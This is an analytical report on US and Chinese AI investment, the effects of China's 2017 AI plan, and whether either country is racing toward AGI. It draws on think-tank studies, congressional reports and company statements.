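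3. **Count the same kind of spending.** The American figure includes projects abroad and spending unrelated to AI. Replace it with Goldman Sachs' estimate of $581 billion for AI investment inside the United States.

| Comparison | China | United States | US spending as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | $295 billion | $794 billion | 2.7 |
| After step 1 | $59 billion | $794 billion | 13.5 |
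| After step 2 | $139 billion | $794 billion | 5.7 |
| After step 3 | $139 billion | $581 billion | 4.2 |

The first step on its own makes the comparison worse, because it sets one part of China's spending against nearly all of America's. Trivium China makes this kind of comparison when it calls the Chinese plan "peanuts" beside the American companies' budgets. The final figures still do not cover exactly the same spending, because Goldman Sachs includes a wider range of companies than Rhodium Group does, and Rhodium Group's total may include some Chinese spending abroad. The United States appears to be spending roughly four to six times as much as China in 2026.

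Lower prices in China narrow the gap further. Bloomberg reports that data centers generally cost less there because labour, components and construction are cheaper and local governments offer incentives. If a dollar bought 30 percent more in China, the country's $139 billion would be worth about $181 billion at American prices, and the ratio would fall from 4.2 to 3.2. The 30 percent is only an illustration, and the true figure would depend heavily on chip prices, since chips are a large part of the cost.

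The gap in electrical capacity is smaller than the gap in spending. American data centers had 52 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and Chinese ones had 28, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by Crowdfund Insider. The agency expects 100 gigawatts in the United States and 67 in China by 2030. These figures measure electricity, not computing, and include data centers that do little AI work. A gigawatt may support less computing in China, since Chan notes that Huawei's AI systems use power less efficiently than comparable American ones.

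### Was China spending three times as much as the United States?

In 2023 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American company Scale AI, testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee. Time reported that Wang said China was spending three times more than the United States on developing AI tools. Fox News reported the claim as a comparison of spending by the two governments. These are very different claims, because companies do most of the spending in the United States.

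For this claim, Wang compared expected AI spending across all of China, $14.75 billion, with the US government's request for AI funds, $5.5 billion. The Chinese figure appears in *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), a report by China's state broadcaster, CGTN. It is a forecast by the market research firm IDC of all AI spending in China that year, by companies as well as the government. The American figure comes from the law firm Pillsbury's summary of President Biden's 2024 budget request. The summary gives no total, but the AI items it lists for the various agencies add up to about $5.3 billion.

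IDC's own figures allow a fairer comparison. *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023) puts the American share at more than half of the world total, or over $77 billion. That is more than five times the Chinese figure Wang used, so "three times more" was wrong as a claim about countries.

Government spending is harder to compare. Chinese guidance funds put between $7.7 billion and $18 billion a year into AI companies, depending on the period, while US federal AI contracts and grants averaged $1.7 billion a year. On those numbers, the Chinese state spent at least four times as much. But guidance funds own shares that they may later sell, and some of their money comes from partners, whereas the US government was paying for research and services.

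The difference between Chinese and US government spending could become much larger. If the $295 billion plan goes ahead, mostly with public money, it could cost the Chinese state tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with just under $3 billion in recent US federal AI contracts. But this would mostly reflect who pays for data centers in each country. American companies would still spend several times as much as Chinese companies and the Chinese state combined.

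Wang also had a commercial interest in the comparison. Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022 and was pushing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

### Who is paying, and can they keep paying?

American technology companies used to pay for data centers mainly with cash from their existing businesses, but that cash is running short. A company's free cash flow is what it has left after running costs and capital spending. For Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together, it fell from $191 billion in 2025, or about $95 billion per half-year, to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group.

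The five companies have made up the difference by borrowing. They raised a net $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Most of it was long-term bonds, so the build-out now depends on whether investors keep lending.

China's big technology companies have similar trouble. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 170 billion yuan of free cash flow in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. A company can have negative free cash flow without being in difficulty. Tencent's was minus 13.8 billion yuan in the second quarter, but it would have been plus 37.6 billion without advance payments for computing power, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026). Alibaba's shortfall came from capital spending on construction and equipment, which was 67.7 billion yuan that quarter, while its operations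 brought in 22.9 billion.

Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and share sales than on bonds. InternetUA lists a $10.2 billion share sale by Alibaba, a $29.6 billion loan agreement for ByteDance and a funding round of at least $11.9 billion for DeepSeek. Tencent was considering a bond sale of up to $5 billion, so it may be starting to borrow as American companies do.

Income from AI covers little of the cost so far. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports, using Rhodium Group's figures, that revenue from Chinese companies' AI labs amounts to less than 8 percent of this year's capital spending. China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them. DeepSeek's founder has said the company cannot afford to train the largest models. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's study, expects a lack of money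 to limit China more than a lack of chips in the long run.

By November 20 the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, had fallen 43 percent since late July. A company whose shares fall that far must issue about 75 percent more of them to raise the same amount, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller stake. In the United States, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent on November 5, when, according to Reuters, investors were worried about financing and about returns on AI spending.

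AI spending may continue despite falling prices. In August, before the worst of the falls, Goldman Sachs expected AI investment to rise from 1.8 percent of the American economy in 2026 to 2.8 percent in 2028. Investment in earlier technologies such as railways peaked at between 2 and 5 percent, so spending on this scale has a precedent. But Chinese and American companies increasingly need outside funding to reach it, and a government that wants them to spend more may have to provide some of the money itself. Rhodium Group expects even a more aggressive Chinese state to put its money mainly into chips rather than the labs that build frontier models.

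## How have outside experts judged China's plan?

Analysts outside China have argued since the State Council published its AI plan in 2017 about how much of the country's progress in AI is due to the government. Spending totals don't settle the question. If the plan caused the progress, other governments have some reason to respond with plans and budgets of their own. But the government's budget is a poor guide to China's strength as a rival if Chinese companies would have made the same progress without the plan.

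The assessments came in two waves. From 2017 to 2019, a few specialists judged the plan by its text and the state of Chinese industry at the time. In 2025 and 2026, after DeepSeek released models close to the American frontier, think tanks, consultants and the US Congress took up the question again. Some people contributed to both waves. Paul Triolo wrote about the 2017 plan in its first year and about the 15th Five-Year Plan in 2026. Jimmy Goodrich, who wrote with Triolo in 2018, co-wrote a RAND study in 2025. Because of this overlap, agreement between early and late assessments is weaker confirmation than it would be if they came from entirely different people.

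### What early readers expected

Twelve days after the plan's release, the specialists who translated it published their views in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre compared the plan unfavourably with the Moon landing, which had one clear goal. He thought it read like a "Santa's list" of wishes, with little about how to fulfil them except by spending money. In his view, some passages served only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. But he warned against dismissing the plan, because Chinese officials commit real political capital to such documents. He also thought foreigners exaggerated its international aims, and that Chinese officials cared mainly about problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country.

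Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was also sceptical. In *Beijing's AI Strategy* (2017), he called the plan old-school central planning and found few concrete steps in it. Ministries, provinces and companies had already made AI a priority, so he saw the plan partly as an attempt by the science ministry to win back control of high technology from other agencies. He feared this would harm research, because the ministry's officials had a history of interfering in funding decisions for short-term political ends. Yet he thought the plan might still work, because China was preparing for an effort similar to electrification, which had taken decades and a lot of public money.

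Creemers was right that the goals were vague, and most of the technical ones still can't be scored. Laskai expected the more spectacular ideas to be dropped while the push to spread AI through society continued, which is close to what happened under AI Plus. He was too cautious about the size of the industry. He put it at about 10 billion yuan in 2017 and called the targets a tall order, but by the official count the industry has far exceeded the 2025 target.

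Triolo, then at the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Graham Webster of Yale Law School wrote another part of the translators' collection. They thought government scientists and planners were unlikely to lead China's AI development, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They expected these companies to make China a world leader in several uses of AI by 2030, perhaps without much help from the plan.

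In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) checked this view against the government's first seven months of work. The science ministry had set up an office to coordinate the plan with 15 other agencies. It had also appointed an advisory committee of 27 people, only five of whom came from companies. The four companies the government had chosen to develop particular fields were already working in them. Triolo and Goodrich concluded that the government was taking advantage of AI development already under way in private companies. They also thought companies very probably spent more on AI research than the government did, although the government published no total against which to check this.

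This judgement has held up well for AI models, but private investment in China has since fallen far behind the American level, and state funds have taken over part of the financing. Triolo and Goodrich had cited an estimate that China received 48 percent of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, compared with 38 percent for the United States. They also wondered whether the plan would fade, as earlier Chinese campaigns for big data and the internet of things seemed to have done. It did not, and AI is far more prominent in the latest five-year plan than in the one before.

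Triolo and Goodrich found that China's largest gaps were in basic research and chips. China had fewer than a dozen universities with advanced AI programmes, while the United States had many dozens. Only one Chinese maker of graphics processors, the chips most widely used to train AI, had money from the national chip fund, and it was at least ten years behind the leaders.

In March 2018 Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford, tried to measure China's overall gap with the United States in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. His index scored each country on hardware, data, research and algorithms, and its commercial AI sector. The United States scored 33 out of 100 and China 17, with China ahead only in data. The index measured inputs, such as the number of AI experts, so the scores did not show that Chinese AI systems were half as good. Ding also argued that China's ministries, local governments,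 companies and universities all pursued their own interests rather than joining a single effort directed from the top.

CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) relies more on what its author, Gregory Allen, heard at conferences and meetings in China. He reported that Chinese leaders considered AI essential to military and economic competition but saw China as weak in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors. CNAS is a Washington think tank that works on national security and defence policy, so it is likely to give military aims more weight than civilian ones such as pensions and hospitals, which the 2017 plan also covers.

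The judgement about research went out of date sooner than the one about chips. In 2018 Triolo and Goodrich reported that Tsinghua, China's leading university for AI, had six papers accepted at what is now called NeurIPS, a top machine learning conference. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese researchers' share at such conferences had reached as much as half by 2022. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, but Chan expects each chip to remain well behind Nvidia's best.

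**Could China overtake the United States?** Elsa Kania, the most impressed of the translators, described the plan's research agenda as detailed and well funded, and wrote that China might lead the world in AI and surpass the United States. It has not yet done so at the frontier, where every model that has advanced the field since 2023 came from an American developer, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026). Kania wrote only that China had the potential, and the plan runs until 2030, so her forecast has not failed yet. But large language models brought China close to the frontier, not the research areas she picked out from the plan, such as swarm intelligence, brain-inspired AI and quantum-accelerated machine learning.

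Triolo and Webster also thought that a Chinese company with the world's best language technology for Chinese users might not be able to sell it in other languages. But today's language models handle many languages, and Chan reports that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

### The second wave

By 2025 few specialists doubted that Chinese AI was good. Specialists disagreed about which government measures had helped and how worried other countries should be.

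*Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, looked at Chinese AI policy from chips to applications. It concluded that the policy would probably speed up China's already rapid progress, especially through support for research, talent, cheaper compute and applications. *AI Race* (2025), a RAND newsletter about the study, mentions that some of the effort is wasteful. The study's claim is modest, since a policy can speed up progress without having started it. It is also hard to test, because although Chinese models have kept improving since June 2025, they might have done so under a different policy.

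RAND's China Research Center has since published a broader report on Chinese industrial policy, paid for by a gift from the philanthropist Michael Tang, other donations and its own income. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. The center aims to help American and allied policymakers and their publics understand China, so it may focus on government policy, which its readers can respond to with their own policies.

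*China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* (2025), by the Berlin think tank MERICS, divides AI into chips, software frameworks (the standard tools for building models), and the models and applications themselves. Government support is heaviest for chips. The national chip fund has had three phases of 139, 204 and 340 billion yuan (683 billion in total), and provinces and cities have added their own money. Big technology companies develop the software frameworks. For models, the main direct subsidy MERICS found was vouchers from local governments, which typically cover 20 to 50 percent of a startup's computing costs. Shenzhen offers the most of any city, up to 500 million yuan a year for all its companies together.

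China was closest to the frontier in models, where the government had spent the least. In March 2025 five Chinese models were among the top 20 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on blind votes by users, and DeepSeek's R1 was sixth. But in 2024 Nvidia sold more than a million of its H20 chips in China, while Huawei sold only 200,000 AI chips. This does not prove that the chip money was wasted. Chips are harder and more expensive to make, and American export controls apply to them directly, so the government had good reason to put most of its money there.

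MERICS's description of the Chinese chip market was soon out of date. Chinese companies' share of AI chip sales was much larger in 2025, after Washington restricted sales of the H20. MERICS wrote its study partly for European governments that are considering developing their own set of technologies, so the study pays more attention to self-reliance than to whether AI has made Chinese firms more productive.

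In DigiChina's March 2026 forum, experts saw the government steering companies mainly through incentives. Charles Sun said Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips because subsidies make them more competitive, but he is less sure that the subsidies favour the right technologies. Ben Murphy of CSET said Chinese companies have long had trouble turning research breakthroughs into products. State universities and institutes produce a far larger share of those breakthroughs than they do in the United States. The new plan again calls for companies to lead innovation, more prominently than before, and Murphy reads this as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse.

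The forum's authors judged a document that was only weeks old, so most of their expectations remain untested. Several of them work on Chinese policy documents for a living, so they may see more meaning in a change of wording than a company manager would.

Chan's testimony to a House committee in April 2026 covers four areas in which he thinks China is competing:

- **Efficiency.** Chinese developers have less compute, so they design models that need less. Many of their models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and some store the parameters as less precise numbers.
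- **Adoption.** Developers give models away, which has made them popular abroad. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.
- **Physical products.** Chinese companies put AI into cars, drones and robots. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.
- **Chips.** The government is trying to bring nearly the whole supply chain into China.

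Chan argued that government priorities and shortages of chips and capital had pushed the industry in these directions. Later evidence supports him on adoption. Rhodium Group counted more than 2 billion downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face in 2025, or 41 percent of the total, compared with 31 percent for American models. He may have underestimated how much Chinese leaders would come to care about the frontier. Days before he testified, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. Rhodium Group argues that Mythos made China's frontier ambitions more urgent, because Chinese organisations cannot fix flaws that only an American model can find.

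### What Congress sees

Reports written for Congress give the Chinese government a larger and more threatening role. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission devoted chapter 8 of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published in November, to AI. The phrase "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack" in the chapter's title attributes a single aim to thousands of companies and agencies. The commission made 30 recommendations across all subjects, ten of them priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

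Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American national security and to recommend action. Given that task, the commission is likely to look for coordination and risk, and may see them in decisions that companies made for ordinary business reasons.

*Two Loops*, an earlier paper by one of its analysts (Luong, 2026), has this problem. Luong wrote that China had "opted to go all in" on open AI. Wide use of open models helps developers improve them, and better models then attract more users. Luong gives good evidence that the models are widely used. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. It is less clear that China as a whole chose this strategy. Sun describes DeepSeek's open releases as a commercial bet that happens to suit the government. MERICS found in 2025 that many Chinese companies released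 slightly older models and kept their best ones closed. According to Rhodium Group, by August 2026 some developers had adopted licences that require larger commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

In November 2026 the chairmen of House committees published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Two of the five findings in the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) version explain China's success in different ways. One is that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. The other is that releasing open-weight models is a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on China. Both could be true, but the first would make the 2017 plan much less important.

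The chairmen wanted Congress to act. They opened with a comparison to Huawei and ZTE, whose telecoms equipment American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at public expense. Their first group of recommendations was about building an American alternative.

Chan had already disputed part of the explanation at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". He told the committee that distillation was a serious problem but could improve a model only to a limited extent. He said Chinese developers had also published real innovations, which American researchers recognised.

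### Rhodium Group's index

In August 2026 Rhodium Group published an index that is the most detailed numerical comparison so far of China and the United States in AI. It divides the technology behind AI into eight layers and converts market shares in each into a score from 0 to 4. It scores the United States separately from the "other G7+", a group of American partners that includes the other G7 countries, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

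| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (telecoms networks and cables) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

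Rhodium Group concludes that the United States cannot match China's scale alone and needs a coalition. A simple average of the eight rows supports this, with China at 1.7, the United States at 1.3, and the United States and its partners together at 2.2. But the result depends on which layers are included. With only semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and AI models, the United States averages 2.1 and China 1.4. Ding's index, which put the United States far ahead in 2018, did not include minerals or drones, so comparing the two indexes cannot show how much China has gained since then.

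Some of the scores need careful interpretation. The American score for semiconductors looks low for the home of Nvidia. Rhodium Group describes it as an average of chipmaking equipment, materials and fabrication, so it seems to leave out chip design, which is Nvidia's business. The score for connected devices gives equal weight to smartphones, PCs, industrial robots, electric vehicles and drones, although these markets differ greatly in size. China scores 3.8 for drones, and without them its score for devices would fall from 2.6 to about 2.3.

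The AI models row is the hardest to interpret. China scores slightly higher than the United States, and Rhodium Group calls the layer a tie between China and the G7+. Yet it also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023, on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The row covers both performance and adoption, so China's lead in downloads can make up for weaker models. Downloads tend to overstate adoption because they are free and a company that downloads a model may never use it. Rhodium Group also notes that customers can switch models easily and that open models bring in little direct revenue.

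The index is only a few months old, so there has been little time to test it. It measures where each country stands and isn't meant to explain how China got there. Rhodium Group, which advises businesses and governments on China, calls the report independent and nonpartisan. Its clients have a practical interest in supply chains and market access, which may explain why the index covers so much more than AI. In the preface to another Rhodium study, *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that Chinese state intervention is becoming broader and affecting global markets more.

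### Did the plan cause the progress?

Scholars disagree on how to describe China's approach. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) lists "frugal innovation", "self-reliance" and state control among the common descriptions. The disagreement arises partly because people use "the plan" to mean everything the Chinese state does. The national chip fund began in 2014, three years before the plan, and provincial governments, which are part of the state, sometimes work against the central government's priorities. The state may have mattered a great deal and the 2017 plan little.

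**The case for the companies.** Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were investing in AI before the plan existed. Baidu released PaddlePaddle, the first major Chinese software framework for AI, in 2016. The government's choice of companies also poorly predicted who would build the best-known models. The government assigned Alibaba to develop smart cities, but Alibaba's greatest success abroad has been its language models. DeepSeek was not among the chosen companies because a hedge fund founded it only in 2023. MERICS calls it a "surprise disruptor". By 2025 DeepSeek had the third most downloads of any developer on Hugging Face, after Alibaba and the American company Meta.

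Chinese AI companies have also competed fiercely, in ways the state would not have planned. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, David Lin (2026) argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent for business customers, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its latest model by 75 percent. Companies also offer millions to hire researchers away from rivals. Lin thinks the central government is struggling to impose order on more than 5,000 AI firms.

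Some of the best Chinese AI work came from a shortage of computing power that the government did not want. Chan attributes the developers' focus on efficiency largely to this shortage, which resulted from American export controls and a lack of capital.

The state has arguably helped Chinese AI developers. According to MERICS, the authorities quickly banned the leading Western models, so Chinese models did not have to compete with them at home. State-backed laboratories and universities also train much of the country's top AI talent and have produced startups. The 2017 plan called for new AI degrees and more graduate places. A student who began a four-year degree in 2018 would have graduated in 2022, just before companies began hiring heavily for work on language models. This timing is consistent with the plan having increased the supply of AI graduates, but it is unclear how many of those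 students would have studied AI anyway.

State guidance funds have also built up 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) in committed capital for all industries over two decades, according to ChinaTalk, which credits them with a crucial role in electric cars, renewable energy and telecoms. Only some of that money has gone to AI. The case for state funding is stronger in chips. MERICS finds that SMIC and YMTC, which benefited most from the national chip fund, now dominate Chinese chipmaking. Without SMIC, Huawei would have had nowhere in China to make its AI chips when American restrictions cut it off from its Taiwanese supplier.

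Law can help too. Angela Zhang, a law professor who wrote for DigiChina, argues that Chinese regulators often let a new technology grow and step in once problems appear. They act first where companies cannot start without new rules. They approved trials of driverless cars and wrote rules for them early, and robotaxis now operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States. But regulation has also held companies back. Zhang notes that an earlier crackdown on technology companies frightened investors. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the government has alternated between promoting growth and tightening control since 2017. If policy changed direction several times, it is harder to credit the original plan with the whole result.

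**Duplicated projects and idle data centers.** According to Lin, more than 30 provincial-level governments back their own AI champions, and some fund companies based in other provinces. Anhui's AI plan justifies its investments by citing competition with other regions, not national security or instructions from Beijing. As early as January 2018, Beijing announced a new AI park that Triolo and Goodrich doubted would matter, because it had few resources and companies preferred districts where the industry was already established. The later rush to build data centers left some with too little work.

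The waste on empty data centers shows that the central government did not control how local officials carried out its wishes, but it does not show that the policy failed. Suppose ten provinces each fund an AI company and nine collapse. Most of the money is lost, but if the tenth company succeeds and would not have survived without the funding, the policy still produced a leading developer. Judging whether this happened would require comparing companies that received support with similar ones that did not.

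A third explanation is that Chinese companies depended on American technology. They have trained models on the outputs of American ones, rented American chips in data centers abroad and, in some cases, used smuggled chips. Rhodium Group says it is difficult to tell how much of China's frontier progress depends on these methods, because American companies and officials cannot reliably see who is using American chips and models. The House chairmen therefore go further than the evidence allows when they claim that much of the progress rests on American models. American help also doesn't account for the efficiency methods that Chinese developers have introduced themselves.

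The evidence suggests that the state mattered more in chips than in models. Chinese chip companies probably could not have come this far without it, although the state's main chip programme is older than the 2017 plan. In models, private companies did most of the work, helped by a protected market, publicly funded education and openly available research by others. The plan itself probably mattered most as a signal that made local officials and investors more willing to back AI. RAND's view that policy speeds up existing progress fits this evidence better than the idea of a master plan. Rival governments therefore cannot reliably judge what Chinese developers can do from the 2017 plan or the Chinese state's AI budget.

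## Is China racing, and who gains from saying so?

People who call AI a race usually assume that China is trying to reach AGI first. "China" can mean the government or the companies that build the models, and the two may want different things. Either could want AGI but lack the money to reach it before the Americans.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote this main claim in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes, and almost all the people who describe AI as a race are in the West. In his view, the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other.

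He thinks the first country to build advanced AI could plausibly use it to speed up its own AI research and then stay ahead indefinitely, but he denies that China is acting on this belief.

### What the government wants

The State Council does not mention AGI or superintelligence in its AI Plus policy, as Transformer points out. The NDRC, China's main planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that thinks of AI this way has less reason to fear coming second, since countries that adopted electricity late still got its benefits.

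Several American specialists read Chinese policy the same way. Karson Elmgren of RAND says the Chinese government is more focused on "concrete problems like economic growth and industrial upgrading", according to The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?* Graham Webster, an early reader of the 2017 plan, told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a heroic story in which one lab crosses a frontier and humanity enters a new era. He doesn't see that "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion.

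In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. The advisers saw current methods as a promising step, but probably not enough for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also found no sign of a state AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require.

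The evidence about computing power is more convincing than the wording of policies. Officials can easily leave AGI out of a public document, but they would struggle to hide hundreds of thousands of scarce chips in one place. The evidence could change, though. The $295 billion network of data centers that officials were reportedly drafting in 2026 would give state companies much more computing power. It appears intended to serve users across the economy, but the government could later reserve part of it for a few labs.

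The government may also have plans it does not publish. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". It also notes that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Amadori and colleagues, however, cite reports that China warned its AI leaders not to travel to the United States, because they might reveal confidential information or be detained as bargaining chips.

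*Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had thought the government was unlikely to lose its enthusiasm for open models soon. If it does limit access to the best ones, it will be acting more like a government that wants to protect a lead in AI.

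The best evidence that the Chinese state is racing is its 2017 plan, which refers to a first-mover advantage and sets a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In the plan, the State Council also called for closer integration of military and civilian AI, and Gregory Allen found two years later that Chinese leaders considered AI essential to military competition. These ambitions make it hard to argue that China does not care about its position. But an army can want better drones and faster intelligence analysis without wanting AGI, and a country can try to lead an industry without believing that the first to reach some threshold wins everything.

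China's drive to make its own chips is also ambiguous evidence of a race to AGI. In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls on advanced chips. In April 2025 it banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, according to Paul Triolo's essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review. A government that has lost access to foreign chips would want its own whether it planned to build AGI or only to run AI in factories and hospitals. China's national chip fund also dates from 2014, long before officials in Washington began to worry about Chinese AGI. Still, a large domestic supply of chips would make a sprint for AGI possible if China's leaders later decided to try.

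The Council on Foreign Relations writes that China is following a somewhat different AI strategy from America's "by choice or by necessity". If Chinese leaders prefer practical uses of AI, they may stick with them even when chips are plentiful, but if they emphasise them because they cannot get enough chips, their priorities could change within a few years.

### What the labs want

Some Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. In July 2026 Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, announced he would take no pay until the company achieved AGI, according to National Business Daily's *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布* (2026).

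The most detailed statement came a day later from Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. In a memo to employees, he announced "Touch High", a plan for Zhipu to focus on AGI research rather than short-term income for two years. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the plan's four priorities: long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and safety.

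An internal letter from Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, published in full in Wallstreetcn's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), suggests that American companies are not the only ones racing to AGI. Tang calls AGI the end point and writes that not reaching the summit is failure. He wants AI systems to rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment, so that human engineers no longer limit the speed of progress. This is recursive self-improvement, which is supposed to make a lead permanent. He also writes that AI must serve "national strategy" and that Zhipu's work should help guard national security.

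Other parts of the memo fit the idea of a race less well. Tang defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. This is a much higher standard than matching people at most mental work, so Zhipu and an American lab could disagree about who had won. Tang also argues that safety comes from openness, and Zhipu has released GLM-5.2, its most capable open model, for anyone to download and use in paid services. A company that wanted to keep a decisive lead would not normally give rivals a model like that.

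The memo may also have been meant for investors. Two days before Tang sent it, Zhipu sold HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) of new shares. The day before the sale, the first group of early shareholders had become free to sell theirs. National Business Daily notes that Zhipu and MiniMax both faced new pressure from the stock market as these restrictions on selling ended. Talk of AGI helps a company that wants its shareholders to wait for profits. But Zhipu has said it will spend the money from the share sale by the end of 2027, and 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) interprets the memo as an explanation of where the money will go.

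Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's top prize, argue that AGI needs a body that can interact with the physical world. A lab that shares this view has reason to put money into robots rather than enormous data centers. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the Chinese case against relying on language models "self-serving", because American companies are strongest in language models.

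### What the labs could afford

If Zhipu spends its $4 billion evenly until the end of 2027, it will spend about $2.7 billion a year. Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025, roughly 30 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because much of Microsoft's spending pays for computers that serve customers, and Zhipu has other sources of money. The gap in income is even wider, at nearly 190 times. Zhipu's platform for selling access to its models was earning 1.7 billion yuan (about $250 million) a year in March 2026, while Anthropic's annual rate had passed $47 billion by June, according to Wallstreetcn.

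Alibaba is much richer, but it too is spending far less than its largest American competitors. Chan concludes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if compute and a race to AGI were all that mattered. The Chinese state could narrow the gap by giving a few labs money and chips, but Rhodium Group expects state support to go mainly to chipmakers.

The Chinese labs with the clearest ambition to build AGI lack the resources to outspend American companies, and the government, which could help them, has not made AGI a priority. Some Chinese companies are therefore trying to be first, but it is doubtful that the state is. This weakens the case for a much larger American budget, although a lab with little money might still find a cheaper way to catch up.

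### How companies use the race claim

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in government funding to compete. Transformer, which retells the story from the New Yorker, quotes an official who concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Nine years later, there is no public evidence of such a project.

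Defense contractors have made similar arguments. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI and data software to armed forces, has said that either America or its adversaries China and Russia will own AI. Palantir and Scale AI both pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI had wrongly told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War".

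These companies would have gained from bigger budgets whether or not China was racing, but that does not show that their warnings produced the contracts. The Pentagon had other reasons to buy AI, and in 2021 a government commission had recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. But the commission was not independent of the industry, since its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had been the head of Google and several members came from technology companies.

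Companies also use the race claim to argue against regulation. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

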